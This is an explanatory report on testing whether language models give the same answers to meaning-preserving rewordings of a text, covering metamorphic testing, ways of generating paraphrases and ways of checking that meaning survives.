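# Testing whether a system has captured the meaning of a text by rewording it

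## What a meaning-preserving rewording is and why it can serve as a test

People can say the same thing in different words, and a listener who has understood it should respond the same way to each version. Testing by rewording applies this idea to computer systems that read text. A tester rewords a text without changing its meaning, gives the system both versions and compares the answers. Software engineers worked out the logic in the 1990s for programs that search and calculate. Researchers now also use it to test language models, the systems behind chatbots, which produce text by repeatedly predicting the next piece.

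Suppose a library lets its members renew a loan once, unless another member has reserved the book. The library gives its rules to a language model, which answers members' questions. A tester puts one question to the model in three wordings:

| Wording | Answer |
|---|---|
| Can I renew a book that another member has reserved? | No |
| If another member has reserved a book, can I renew it? | No |
| Another member has put a reservation on a book I have out. Am I able to extend my loan? | Yes, once |

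The rules and the question stayed the same, but the last answer differs from the other two. "No" and "Yes, once" cannot both be right. The main attraction of the method is that the tester can see this without having read the library's rules.

### When two texts mean the same

A *semantics-preserving transformation* changes the wording or form of a text but keeps its meaning the same for the purpose at hand. The result is a *rewording*. A *paraphrase* is a rewording that uses different words in the same language, so a German version of the library question is a rewording but not a paraphrase, and so is a version that changes only the layout.

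The wording has to change, because a near-copy of the original proves very little. *perturber* (2026), which describes a service that generates rewordings for tests, therefore reports how much the wording of each text changed, along with a verdict on whether the meaning survived. The change can be large. Macbeth, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *A Broader Range for ‘Meaning the Same Thing’*, had a program generate 432 English sentences from one language-free representation of an event. One was "John died because he could not breathe." Another, which shared almost no words with it, began "The cause of the end of John's life" and went on to mention his inability to take a breath.

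The usual working definition of sameness of meaning is *mutual entailment*, where each text implies the other. *A Survey of Paraphrasing and Textual Entailment Methods* (Androutsopoulos and Malakasiotis, 2009) defines paraphrase this way. In its definition, one text entails another if a human who reads and trusts the first would conclude that the second is most likely true. The survey also gives a version in logic. If φ₁ and φ₂ are the logical forms of two texts, and B is the background knowledge that all speakers of the language share, the texts are paraphrases when φ₁ and B together imply φ₂, and φ₂ and B together imply φ₁.

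An example from Androutsopoulos and Malakasiotis shows why entailment in both directions matters. "Leonardo da Vinci painted the Mona Lisa" entails "Mona Lisa is the work of Leonardo da Vinci" if the background knowledge, B, includes the rule that whatever a person paints is that person's work. The reverse entailment requires knowing that the Mona Lisa is a painting, because other works, such as symphonies, are not painted. The two sentences are therefore paraphrases only if B also includes that fact. They concede that it is sometimes unclear what belongs in B.

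A rewording that depends on a fact about the world tests knowledge of that fact as well as understanding of the text. *From Form(s) to Meaning* (Ohmer, Bruni and Hupkes, 2024) uses an example from the philosopher Gottlob Frege, in which "the morning star" and "the evening star" both name the planet Venus. Someone who does not know this may well answer the same question differently for each name, despite fully understanding both versions.

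Questions are neither true nor false, so the definition must be extended slightly to cover them. Androutsopoulos and Malakasiotis use the same placeholder name in both questions for the unknown thing being asked about, then check the implications as they would for statements. If "Who painted the Mona Lisa?" entails "Whose work is the Mona Lisa?", a system that finds an answer to the first question can also use it to answer the second.

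### Three standards of sameness

"The same meaning" can refer to at least three different requirements, so a test result is hard to interpret unless the tester says which one they used.

Two sentences have the same *truth conditions* if no possible situation makes one true and the other false. Mutual entailment is meant to capture this standard. Many practical tests require only the *same correct answer*, so a change may alter what the text says as long as the right response to the task remains the same. The *same intention* depends on what the speaker wanted to convey or get done, which includes attitude and emphasis as well as facts.

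A pair of sentences from Bhagat and Hovy (2013), in *What Is a Paraphrase?*, pulls these apart:

- The school said that their buses seat 40 students each.
- The school said that their buses cram in 40 students each.

Both sentences describe the same buses carrying the same number of students, and "40" correctly answers "How many students does each bus take?" whichever sentence the system reads. But the speaker who chose "cram in" was complaining about the buses, or at least hinting at a complaint. The pair therefore fails the standard of intention, although the sentences have the same truth conditions if connotation is ignored. It would also fail the standard of the correct answer if the task were to judge whether the sentence sounds favourable.

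A rewording can also keep the correct answer to a task while changing the text's truth conditions. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) tested programs for *sentiment analysis*, which label a text as positive, negative or neutral. One of their tests took a tweet asking an airline to be the first to fly to Cuba and replaced "Cuba" with "Canada". The new tweet asks for a different flight but has the same tone, so its label should stay the same. Ribeiro and colleagues describe such changes as label-preserving. A *label-preserving rewording* is therefore one that keeps the correct answer to a task, even if it adds or drops small details.

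Whether a change preserves the label depends on how fine-grained the labels are. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, gives synonym replacement as a reasonable test for sentiment, since swapping a word for its synonym should leave the predicted label the same. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025) points out that changing "What's the tallest building?" to "What's the highest building?" doesn't affect the answer, but changing "The movie was great" to "The movie was superb" may raise a sentiment score. If the only labels are positive and negative, the film example causes no problem. With a score from 0 to 100, it could produce a failure that is the tester's error rather than the system's.

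Some purposes require a rewording to preserve more than this. *Language Invariant Properties in Natural Language Processing* (2021) includes the author's apparent identity among the things a transformation should preserve, so a paraphrase of a text by a 25-year-old woman should not read as if an old man had written it. That would matter to a translator of novels, but it hardly matters for the library, where the standard is the same correct answer under the same rules. The three wordings comfortably meet that standard, though competent readers disagree about many other pairs.

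### The test oracle problem

An ordinary test compares a program's output with the correct output. Software engineers call the source of the correct output a *test oracle*. It may be a list of known answers, a trusted older program or a person who checks by hand. Often the tester has none of these. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues define the *test oracle problem* as the challenge of distinguishing the correct behaviour for a given input from potentially incorrect behaviour.

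Segura, Fraser and colleagues (2016), in *A Survey on Metamorphic Testing*, explain the way round it with a program that computes the sine function. What is the exact value of sin(12)? If the program returns −0.5365, is that correct? Most testers could not tell. They may remember from school, however, that

sin(π − x) = sin(x)

for every x. So the tester runs the program on 12, runs it again on π − 12, and compares the two outputs. Suppose the first is −0.5365 and the second is 0.5365. Rounding cannot explain a difference in sign, so the program has a fault, and the tester has found it without knowing the true value of either sine.

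This is called *metamorphic testing*. A *metamorphic relation* is a rule for how the outputs for two or more related inputs must be related. The original input is called the source test case, and the input derived from it is called the follow-up test case.

The method goes back to *Metamorphic Testing*, a technical report by Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998). Testers paid attention to the tests that exposed an error but usually did nothing more with those that passed, which Chen and colleagues thought wasteful. They proposed assuming that a program that had just passed a test still contained a bug, and building new tests from the old one to catch it. One of their examples is a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a network. Nobody can easily confirm by eye that a route through a large network is the shortest, but if every link works in both directions, the distance from x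 to y must equal the distance from y to x. A tester can therefore swap the endpoints, run the program again, and compare the two distances.

Another of their examples comes closer to rewording. A program solves three simultaneous equations:

- x + 2y + 3z = 1
- 2x + 2y + 3z = 1
- 3x + 3y + 3z = 1

The program returns x = 0, y = 0, z = ⅓, which substitution confirms is correct. The tester then swaps the second and third equations. The order of the equations does not affect their solution, yet the program now reports that there is no solution. The fault was in how the program chose which equation to work from, and it happened not to affect the result in the original order. Checking the first answer would therefore have missed the fault.

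Segura and colleagues note that engineers had checked numerical programs against identities before 1998. They say the report made the approach more general, since a metamorphic relation need not be an equality. For example, a search engine should return at least as many results for "metamorphic" as for "metamorphic testing", because adding a keyword narrows the search. When they tried this on Google, they got about 4.2 million and 8,380 results, which satisfies the relation. If the longer query had returned more, they could have told that something was wrong without knowing the true count.

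The oracle problem is especially severe for language models. In *From Untestable to Testable*, Terragni (2026) attributes part of this to how developers now build systems. They used to collect thousands of labelled examples to train a model for a task, and could keep some back for testing. Now they write instructions for a ready-made model, so they never collect those examples. Many requests also have several acceptable responses, and people asked to mark them may disagree. A tester needs to work out a metamorphic relation only once. Terragni notes that a machine can then apply it to as many inputs as the tester can find, potentially millions, with no human marking the answers.

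### The rule for text

Let x be a text, f(x) the system's answer to it, and T a transformation. The metamorphic relation for rewordings is

f(T(x)) = f(x) for every T that preserves meaning.

A system that satisfies the rule has *invariance*, meaning that its answer stays the same when only the wording changes. *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2021) defines consistency in almost the same words. In this report, *consistency* has the slightly wider sense of agreement among a system's answers, whether or not they are correct.

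Cho and colleagues write the rule as an implication: if x₂ is a paraphrase of x₁, then f(x₁) = f(x₂). When the answers differ, either the system has failed or x₂ was not a paraphrase, and the tester cannot determine which from the formula alone. If the answer is one of three labels, the tester can check equality by comparing strings, but if it is a paragraph, "No" and "I'm afraid you can't renew it" have to count as equal. Since a language model can give different answers to the same text, f(x) has to stand for its usual answer or the distribution of its answers, rather than the answer from a single run.

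A case that Cho and colleagues found in a 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-4 illustrates the rule. The model had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither ("neutral"). It answered "neutral" for the original pair, but after a paraphrase it answered that the sentence followed. This disagreement alone was enough to flag the case. The correct answer was "neutral", because nothing established that the man was performing for anyone; he could have been playing at home.

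They kept the instructions to the model fixed and reworded only the text it was to judge. In the library example, the tester likewise rewords the member's question but not the rules. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing that developers should train language models for self-consistency, includes a wider range of changes: to the phrasing of the instructions, to the length of the prompt and to details about the user that are irrelevant to the request.

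Some useful relations require the answer to change. A member might ask, "Does a reservation by another member stop me from renewing?" The facts are the same as in the original question, but the right answer is now "Yes". Ribeiro and colleagues use a separate type of test for changes that should move the output in a known direction. For example, adding "You are lame." to a tweet about an airline should not make the predicted sentiment more positive. Neither this directional type nor the invariance type needs labelled answers. The directional type guards against a system that ignores its input, since such a system would pass every invariance test.

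### Consistency is not accuracy

A program that always returned 0 would satisfy the identity sin(π − x) = sin(x) without computing sines. A language system can also be consistent without being correct. *Accurate, yet inconsistent?* (2021) describes a small model trained to judge whether pairs of sentences were equivalent. It ended up labelling every pair "equivalent", so it scored 100% for consistency even though it could not do the task.

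Wrong answers can agree in less obvious ways. Ohmer and colleagues give the example of a model that is asked for the capital of Morocco in English and in German. It answers "Marrakesh" in English and "Marrakesch" in German. Both answers are wrong, since the capital is Rabat, but they name the same city, so the model is consistent. It has apparently treated the two questions as the same but lacks the right fact about Morocco. *MultiLoKo* (2025), a set of test questions in 31 languages, likewise notes that a model may move knowledge between languages very well and still be "simply consistently wrong".

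If a question has one right answer, a system that gives it for every wording must be consistent, but a consistent system can still be wrong. If the system answers "No" to one wording of the library question and "Yes, once" to another, at least one answer must be wrong, though the test doesn't show which. A system that answered "Yes, once" to all three wordings would pass the test but misinform the members every time.

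Cho and colleagues measured how often this happens, using data with known correct answers. They ran 36 metamorphic relations, most of them requiring equal answers, on three models from 2023 and 2024. In about 53% of roughly 561,000 test groups, the relation held and the answer to the original text was correct. In about 27%, the relation held but that answer was wrong, so about a third of the passes hid an error. Some of these errors came from how the answers were marked. One of the four tasks was to name the relation between two people or things. The data listed several possible relations for each text, but the researchers kept only one, chosen at random, and the share of wrong-but-passing cases on this task reached 57%. The share was still 21% for answering questions about a passage and 23% for judging whether one sentence follows from another.

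Checking against known answers also misses some errors. In a further 11% of groups, the model answered correctly on the original text but the relation failed, usually, the researchers suggest, because the model got the altered text wrong. A conventional test would have recorded these cases as successes. A tester who can run both kinds of check should do so, though passing both doesn't settle whether a system has understood anything.

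### Where a tester can apply a rewording

In all the examples so far, a person or a separate program rewords the system's input, and the tester compares the answers the system gives to each version.

The system can also do the rewording, by giving a *restatement* of what it was told. The library's model might reply, "You have a book out, someone else is waiting for it, and you want to keep it longer. Is that right?" The member then judges the rewording and can correct a misunderstanding before it leads to a wrong answer. The practice is older than language models. Androutsopoulos and Malakasiotis mention programs for querying a database in ordinary English, which often paraphrased the question back so that users could see whether the program had understood it.

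Finally, a tester can reword text the system wrote itself. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. If the library's model writes "the book has a reservation, and reservations block renewal", a tester can paraphrase that line and have the model continue from the paraphrase. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) discusses requiring that a model behave and perform much the same when all of its intermediate reasoning is paraphrased. If the answer changes, the model may have been relying on something in the exact wording beyond its ordinary meaning.

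## Making rewordings and checking that the meaning survives

A tester can write two rewordings of a library question by hand in a minute, but a test of a language model may need thousands. Every way of producing them in bulk sometimes changes the meaning. If the system's answer also changes, the test records a failure even though the system may have read both texts correctly. Testers therefore usually generate more rewordings than they need and discard those that fail a check.

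### Ways of producing a rewording

A program can reword a text using fixed rules, such as replacing words with synonyms from a list or turning an active sentence into a passive one. These rules need almost no computation, and the tester knows exactly what changed. Bhagat and Hovy drew up a list of 25 such operations and checked it by hand against random samples from two collections of paraphrases. Several later studies use the list, which the table groups by kind of change.

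| Kind of change | Bhagat and Hovy's categories | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing a word with a related one | synonym; antonym; converse; general/specific; part/whole; metaphor | "bought" → "acquired" |
| Naming a different part of the event | actor/action; verb/semantic-role noun; manipulator/device | "rash drivers" → "rash driving" |
| Changing the part of speech | verb/noun; verb/adjective; verb/adverb; noun/adjective; verb-preposition/noun | "try" → "make an attempt" |
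| Changing the grammar | voice; person; tense; aspect; modality; function words; pronoun/co-referent; repetition/ellipsis | "Pat loves Chris" → "Chris is loved by Pat" |
| Drawing on inference or knowledge | semantic implication; approximate numerical equivalence; external knowledge | "125 miles" → "about 200 kilometres" |

These operations do not guarantee that the meaning survives. Bhagat and Hovy describe "quasi-paraphrase", the approximate equivalence that linguists accept, which is looser than the strict equivalence of logic. Their synonyms include "slim" and "skinny", and their modality category lets "finds" become "can find", which may change a claim about what something does into one about what it is able to do. Some substitutions also work only in certain contexts. Wahle (2025), in *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection*, points out that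 "financial institute" can replace "bank" in a sentence about depositing money but not in one about tying up a boat. A program that only looks up words in a list will get the second sentence wrong.

*Back-translation* needs no word list. A program translates the text into another language and back, which usually changes the wording. Peng, Weir and Weeds (2023), in *Testing Paraphrase Models on Recognising Sentence Pairs*, applied this to 63 pairs of paraphrases, using German, and reduced the average word overlap within pairs from 95% to about 60%. They also read the results and corrected any whose meaning had shifted, which would be impractical for a large dataset. The tester has little control over what changes, so it is hard to tell which change caused a failure.

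Human writers can consider a question's purpose when they reword it. Someone who knows the library's rules will see that a rewording must mention the reservation but can call the member a borrower. But human writers are slow and expensive, and rewordings from a small group will reflect that group's habits of speech.

Most testers now ask a language model to write the rewordings. In *Analyzing the Effect of Linguistic Instructions on Paraphrase Generation*, Vahtola, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested how well this works for each of Bhagat and Hovy's 25 categories. For each category, they gave an April 2024 version of GPT-4 the definition and Bhagat and Hovy's examples, and asked for 25 new pairs of sentences. Four annotators then judged every pair. On average, they accepted 84.7% of the pairs as paraphrases but found that only 69.6% made the requested change.

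The model often made an easier change than the one requested. When asked to use a converse, such as "sell" for "buy", it might turn "buy" into "be bought" instead. These pairs were still paraphrases, so they would be a problem only in a test of the effect of converses. Other mistakes changed the meaning. When the model had to remove a repetition, it turned "The cat chased the mouse and the dog chased the squirrel" into a sentence ending "and the dog did, too", so the dog now chases the mouse. The model did worst at actor/action substitution, with results such as "I love teacher" for "I love teaching". Vahtola and colleagues added up to ten more examples for three of the difficult categories but saw no consistent improvement.

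The 15% of pairs that failed as paraphrases probably overstates how often an ordinary request to "paraphrase this" would fail, because the study gave difficult categories as much weight as easy ones. In *Say It Another Way* (Chataigner, Ma and colleagues, 2025), two models that were free to paraphrase as they liked mostly replaced words with synonyms or made the text more formal. These changes are less likely to alter the meaning, but they leave other kinds of variation untested.

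The AUGMENT framework controls how each rewording differs from the original. It covers five types of change: prepositions, synonyms, active and passive voice, formal style, and African American English. For each type, the model gets one rule and an instruction to change nothing else. It produces up to five versions in order of preference. AUGMENT checks whether each version makes the requested change, keeps the meaning, and is something a real user might plausibly write. It keeps the first version that passes all three checks.

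Separating the results by type of rewording shows effects that an average hides. On BBQ, a set of questions that measures social bias, the accuracy of the model Llama-3-8B fell by only 0.12% across all five types together, but it rose by 1.92% with formal style and fell by 1.6% with synonyms. If no reworded version passes the checks, AUGMENT keeps the original sentence. This favours the system being tested, because an unchanged sentence cannot reveal a failure to cope with rewording.

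### Searching for the wording that changes the answer

All these methods produce rewordings without regard to how the system will respond. A tester who wants failures quickly can search for them instead, by trying out changes on the system and keeping those that alter its answer. Chen and Besenk (2026), in *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models*, narrow the search by working out which words the system relies on most. Their most effective version works like this:

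1. Take a text that the system labels correctly, such as a favourable film review.
2. Hide each word in turn and measure how much the system's confidence in its label falls. This is called *occlusion*.
3. Ask a language model to remove the most influential word or replace it with a weaker one. "Superb" might become "good".
4. Discard the new text if it fails a check on meaning or fluency.
5. Give the remaining text to the system and see whether the label changes.

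Chen and Besenk also inserted distracting words from texts that the system had mislabelled. Across three classification tasks and four small models, their approach found 2.3 times as many verified failures as simpler methods. Most of the gain seems to have come from having a language model write the changes. Model-written replacements produced verified failures in 4.27% of cases, compared with 1.48% for deleting a word. Choosing the word by occlusion instead of at random raised the rate only from 3.91% to 4.63%.

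A search for rewordings that change a system's answer can easily succeed by changing the meaning. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from TextFooler, a program that swaps words for supposed synonyms until a classifier changes its label. A review had praised a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride". TextFooler changed this to a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike", and the classifier's label changed from positive to negative. Most readers would agree with the new label, so the example doesn't show that the classifier made a mistake. A search therefore needs stricter checks on meaning than a method that ignores the system's answers. Its failure rate also doesn't estimate how often ordinary users will encounter failures, because the search deliberately looks for rewordings that cause them.

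### Asking people whether the meaning survived

Researchers judge the automatic checks by how well they agree with people, but people's verdicts depend on the question they are asked. Morris and colleagues criticise earlier studies for asking how "similar" two texts were. Readers may well call two sentences similar because they differ by only a few words, even if one of those words reverses the meaning. Morris and colleagues instead showed readers both texts and asked them to rate the statement that the changes preserved the meaning, from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). They proposed accepting a rewording only if its average score was at least 4.

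*How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023) separates the question of whether human readers still give a changed text its original label from the question of whether its meaning survived. A tester who only needs the correct answer to stay the same can use the first question.

Even with clear questions, readers disagree about some kinds of change far more than others. In the AUGMENT study, two people judged each paraphrase and a third broke ties. Chataigner and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the amount expected by chance. Kappa was between 0.75 and 0.79 for formal style but only 0.16 to 0.23 for synonyms. Many of the disputes were about whether a sentence sounded natural, but others were about meaning. For example, one reader accepted "avoided a lot of work" as a paraphrase of "missed a lot of work", and another rejected it.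 The rejection seems reasonable, because people who are ill miss work without avoiding it.

### Entailment in both directions

A program can approximate the definition of mutual entailment directly. Researchers train *natural language inference* models to take two texts and estimate the probability that the first entails the second. Chen and Besenk run such a model twice, swapping the texts the second time, and keep the lower result:

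score(x, x′) = min( P(x entails x′), P(x′ entails x) )

Here x is the original and x′ is the rewording. Taking the minimum prevents a high probability in one direction from making up for a low one in the other.

Suppose a library member writes, "I have a book out that another member has reserved," and asks whether to expect a renewal. A paraphrase reads, "I have a book out." The original entails the paraphrase, so an inference model might score that direction 0.98. But the paraphrase does not imply that anyone has reserved the book, so the model might score the reverse direction 0.03. A tester who checked only the first direction would accept the paraphrase. The system would then correctly change its answer from "No" to "Yes, once", and the test would wrongly record a failure. Checking both directions gives a score of 0.03, so the tester rejects the paraphrase.

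The reverse check alone, which tests whether the paraphrase entails the original, would miss added information. If the original were "I have a book out" and the paraphrase added the reservation, the paraphrase would still entail the original and pass the check. Checking both directions catches both lost and added information, provided that the inference model is right. Researchers also use this two-way check to group a model's answers by meaning.

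The inference model is sometimes wrong. One of Chen and Besenk's own illustrations changes "It provides a fresh perspective" to "It provides a fresh, albeit terrible, perspective." The original does not imply that the perspective is terrible, so the inference from the original to the rewording should fail. Yet the two sentences scored 0.65, far above the cut-off of 0.08. The rewording also passed the fluency check, which rejects a text if it is much less predictable to a language model than the original. In a sentiment test, this change would reverse the correct answer.

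The cut-off of 0.08 is remarkably low. Chen and Besenk chose it by looking at how many apparent failures survived at each setting, and they acknowledge that this could bias the results. But the filter did fairly well when they asked people to judge a sample of 297 variants. People thought that about 82% of the whole sample kept the original label, compared with 179 (94.7%) of the 189 variants that passed the entailment check. The filter therefore removed most of the bad variants, though it also rejected 66 that people considered good. Losing good variants is less harmful than letting bad ones through, unless the lost variants are of a kind that the system handles especially badly.

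### Why high similarity does not guarantee sameness

Comparing *embeddings* is quicker. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model called an encoder produces for a text, and training aims to give texts with similar meanings similar lists. The usual comparison is cosine similarity. If u and v are the embeddings of the two texts,

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖).

The result is 1 when the lists point in the same direction, and it falls as their directions diverge. The tester picks a threshold and keeps every rewording that scores above it. AUGMENT, for example, uses a threshold of 0.75.

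The trouble is that two texts can be very similar and still have opposite meanings. Wahle gives a pair in which one sentence says "Do postpone" and the other "Do not delay". They share a subject and most of their words, but they give contrary advice. Swapping who does what can be just as misleading:

- I have reserved a book that another member has borrowed.
- Another member has reserved a book that I have borrowed.

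The two sentences contain the same words, but only the second means that the library should refuse a renewal. Conversely, Wahle's "Avoid procrastination" and "Stop postponing what you seek to do" have no words in common but mean much the same.

Peng and colleagues measured how much this misleads encoders. For each target sentence, they prepared one paraphrase and three altered copies, made by swapping words in the target once, twice or three times. For example, a sentence in which Bhagat Beni talks about Guru Arjan Dev might become one in which Arjan Dev talks about Guru Bhagat Beni. A good similarity score should rank the paraphrase first. On sentences from Wikipedia, the encoder SimCSE ranked it first for only 42% of targets, compared with 25% for guessing.

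It did better on a set of Quora questions, with 71%, but the genuine paraphrases in that set shared 95% of their words with the target. After back-translation reduced the overlap, the figure fell to 32%. Another encoder, trained specifically on paraphrases, dropped from 67% to 5%, so the scores had largely depended on shared words. Models trained to classify pairs as paraphrases or not were more reliable at this ranking, but adding just five words of new information to a sentence often caused errors.

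These were small encoders, and better ones now exist. In *PTEB*, Frank and Afli (2025) tested five encoders, including some that ranked near the top of a standard leaderboard. They compared the encoders' similarity scores with human ratings of the same sentence pairs, then had a language model paraphrase the sentences and compared again. Agreement with the human ratings fell by an average of 3.9 points on a scale of 100. Some of the drop may come from paraphrases that changed the meaning, but it would be unwise to treat even a good encoder's score as proof that the meaning survived.

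### Using a language model as the judge

A tester can also give a language model both texts and ask it to rate how close they are in meaning. Unlike cosine similarity, this lets the tester explain what matters for the task, for instance that the rewording must keep the reservation but may change the tone.

Before using a language model as a judge, Frank and Afli tested three candidates on English sentence pairs that people had already rated. The best, Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters, had an average rank correlation of 83% with the human ratings. A version with 12 billion parameters did almost as well, but one with a billion reached only 33%. Sentence length also mattered. For sentences of at least 20 words, the average correlation across the three candidates was 64%, and on one set it was 32%. A judge that works for short questions may therefore be unreliable at judging whether a long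 prompt has kept its meaning.

Frank and Afli then used Gemma both to write paraphrases and to judge them. The same errors in interpreting a text may affect both steps, which is also a risk when a model rewords its own test questions. Gemma gave its own paraphrases an average of 4.26 out of 5 for similarity. Three other models gave them between 4.22 and 4.68, so Gemma's score was not unusually high, though all four models could have made the same mistake.

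Human readers checked paraphrases in eight languages other than English and gave them an average score of 4.05. However, 13% of the pairs in Hausa scored 0, and about one pair in six in both French and Swahili scored below Frank and Afli's minimum of 3. Morris and colleagues' objection to the word "similar" also applies to these ratings, since a paraphrase that reverses one condition may still look very similar to the original.

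### How often generated rewordings change the meaning

In 2020, Morris and colleagues examined whether TextFooler and a second synonym-swapping program preserved meaning, as their developers claimed. On a scale up to 5, where 3 meant "not sure", readers gave TextFooler's changes an average of 3.28 and the other program's 2.70. Both averages were well below the proposed minimum of 4.

They then made TextFooler stricter, adding a grammar checker and raising the required similarity for both words and sentences until readers' average ratings were about 4. This cut the share of texts on which TextFooler could change the answer of BERT, a widely used language model of the time, from 85–95% to 5–15%. Much of BERT's apparent weakness had come from rewordings that changed the meaning, although the stricter thresholds probably also blocked some valid rewordings that would have succeeded. BERT still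 had some real failures, such as changing its verdict on a review from negative to positive when "Skip the film" became "Skip the films".

Language models write much better sentences than those programs did, but the AUGMENT study shows that they still need checking. Annotators judged 4,452 paraphrases by GPT-4o, which the study calls ChatGPT, and DeepSeek-V3.1. The study reports how many were valid and, for the rest, which check they failed. Multiplying the two gives the share of all paraphrases that annotators rejected for changing the meaning:

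| Requested change | Valid: ChatGPT | Valid: DeepSeek | Changed meaning: ChatGPT | Changed meaning: DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepositions | 82% | 65% | 2% | 2% |
| Synonyms | 77% | 62% | 9% | 20% |
| Voice | 33% | 39% | 21% | 11% |
| Formal style | 92% | 89% | 2% | 4% |
| African American English | 72% | 76% | 0% | 1% |

Most of the invalid paraphrases sounded odd or made the wrong kind of change, which matters less if the tester only wants the answer to stay the same. But the synonym and voice figures are high enough to distort a test, and they may be too low because each rejected paraphrase counts under only one fault. DeepSeek turned "needed a new roommate" into "needed a novel lodger" and described the interested friends as "fascinated". It also changed "a candidate for a software company" to "a candidate from a software company", which changes who employs the candidate.

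AUGMENT's automatic filter removed only some of these. People judged 67% of the synonym paraphrases it accepted to be valid, and 43% of the changes of voice. This makes the framework's results harder to interpret. For example, the accuracy of the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model fell by nearly 12% on algebra questions after a change of voice. That may be a real weakness, but if the filter did as badly on algebra as it did on the sentences people checked, over half of those rewordings were faulty in some way.

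Chen and Besenk found that filtering made a large difference. When they deleted the most influential word from film reviews, one model changed its answer in 17.57% of cases, but in only 1.71% of the texts that passed the checks on meaning and fluency. Most of this fall is unsurprising, since deleting "boring" from a bad review is hardly a rewording. But the filter also rejected many texts that people thought were fine, so the true rate of unjustified changes may be somewhat higher than 1.71%.

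### Synonyms inside reports of belief

Some rewordings are hard to judge, however good the checking program is, because it is unclear what "the same meaning" requires. Reports of what people believe are a classic example. Suppose a library's loans last a fortnight, and Priya, a member, thinks a fortnight is ten days. "Priya believes that her loan lasts a fortnight" seems true, but "Priya believes that her loan lasts fourteen days" seems false, even though "a fortnight" and "fourteen days" are synonyms.

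One possible reply is that Priya does believe that her loan lasts fourteen days and merely fails to recognise the belief when someone puts it that way. In 1950 the philosopher Benson Mates described a kind of sentence that makes this reply less satisfying. Applied to the library, his pattern gives:

- Nobody doubts that whoever believes that the loan lasts a fortnight believes that it lasts a fortnight.
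- Nobody doubts that whoever believes that the loan lasts a fortnight believes that it lasts fourteen days.

The first sentence is almost certainly true, but the second is false if even one person doubts the claim about belief, rightly or wrongly, as anyone who has talked to Priya might. So even someone who thinks the swap is harmless in a simple report has to explain why it appears to matter here. The logician Alonzo Church answered that such doubts are really about words: whether people who accept one sentence would also accept the other. Philosophers still disagree about whether his answer is enough.

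Mates's puzzle goes further than Frege's example of the morning star and the evening star because it arises even when the words are true synonyms. In Frege's example, the two phrases describe the same planet in different ways, which can explain the puzzle.

Testers should avoid rewording what follows phrases such as "believes that", "knows that" or "asked whether". For example, if the question is "When does Priya think her book is due?", replacing "a fortnight" with "fourteen days" may change the right answer.

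### What a speaker suggests

Two texts can be true in exactly the same situations and still lead a reader to expect different things. "Some of the copies are on loan" usually suggests that at least one is still on the shelf, while "Some of the copies, and possibly all of them, are on loan" does not. The philosopher Paul Grice called this kind of unstated suggestion an *implicature*. The two sentences have the same truth conditions, because in logic "some" does not exclude "all". But a system asked whether a trip to the library is worthwhile may reasonably answer "Probably" to the first version and "Perhaps not" to the second.

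The AUGMENT annotators agreed that the meaning had changed in a related case. The original said that it had been a slow day at a crisis centre, "with only one" man and one woman coming in. The paraphrase said that only two people had come in, "making it a slow day". Readers can infer from the original that the small number explains the slow day, while the paraphrase states it. This change would not affect the answer to a question about how many people came in.

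### Register and speaker

Changing a text's *register*, or level of formality, often changes its content too. Chataigner and colleagues give the example of "We couldn't start the board meeting on time", which became "The commencement of the board meeting proved unattainable." The reworded sentence seems to mean that the meeting never began, not just that it began late. Sometimes the task itself depends on register. Morris and colleagues imagine a classifier that distinguishes modern English from the English of Shakespeare's day. Replacing "why" with "wherefore" preserves the meaning of the passage but changes the correct label.

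Automatic checks may also be biased against some ways of speaking. AUGMENT tests whether a sentence is realistic by measuring how well GPT-Neo, an older language model, predicts it. For African American English, including this test made AUGMENT's filter agree less with human judgements, possibly because GPT-Neo treats normal features of the dialect as errors. A tester who relies on such a check could discard wordings that some users would type.

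The meaning of a sentence sometimes depends on who is speaking. *Language Invariant Properties in Natural Language Processing* gives the example "That was a sick performance," which is probably praise from a 16-year-old at a concert and probably a complaint from a 76-year-old leaving the opera. Rewording it as "That was a superb performance" would therefore preserve the meaning in the first case but reverse it in the second. The two sentences alone are not enough to check whether the meaning survived. The tester has to give the checker the same information about the speaker that the system gets, or choose a rewording that keeps the ambiguity. Keeping the ambiguity is often impossible in translation. In the paper, one Italian version is clearly favourable and another clearly is not.

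Rewording can also change who seems to have written a text. The same paper used programs to guess the gender of reviewers. Men had written 52% of the Italian reviews, but the program attributed 56% to men in the original Italian and 64% after translation into English. In a separate test, a paraphrasing program made hateful tweets milder, in one case by leaving out the word "savage". The milder wording could invalidate a test of whether a system recognises hate speech.

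### How invalid rewordings distort the result

Suppose a tester rewords 1,000 questions and the system's answer changes on 120 of them, or 12%. Someone then reads all the rewordings and finds that 50, or 5%, changed the question's meaning. The system correctly changed its answer on 25 of those, so 2.5 of the 12 percentage points come from the tester's errors. The other 9.5 points may be real failures.

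If the tester discards the 50 invalid rewordings, 95 changed answers remain out of 950, which is exactly 10%. In general, let r be the observed rate of change, q the share of rewordings that are invalid, and c the share of those on which the answer changes. The rate for valid rewordings is then

(r − qc) / (1 − q) = (0.12 − 0.05 × 0.5) / 0.95 = 0.10.

As the share of invalid rewordings grows, the correction soon becomes more important than the result. If 20% of the rewordings were invalid, roughly the share of DeepSeek's synonym paraphrases that changed the meaning, and c were still one half, the tester's error would account for 10 of the 12 percentage points. The failure rate on valid rewordings would be only 2.5%. A system that made no mistakes would still appear to fail 10% of the time, so the test could hardly distinguish a good system from an excellent one.

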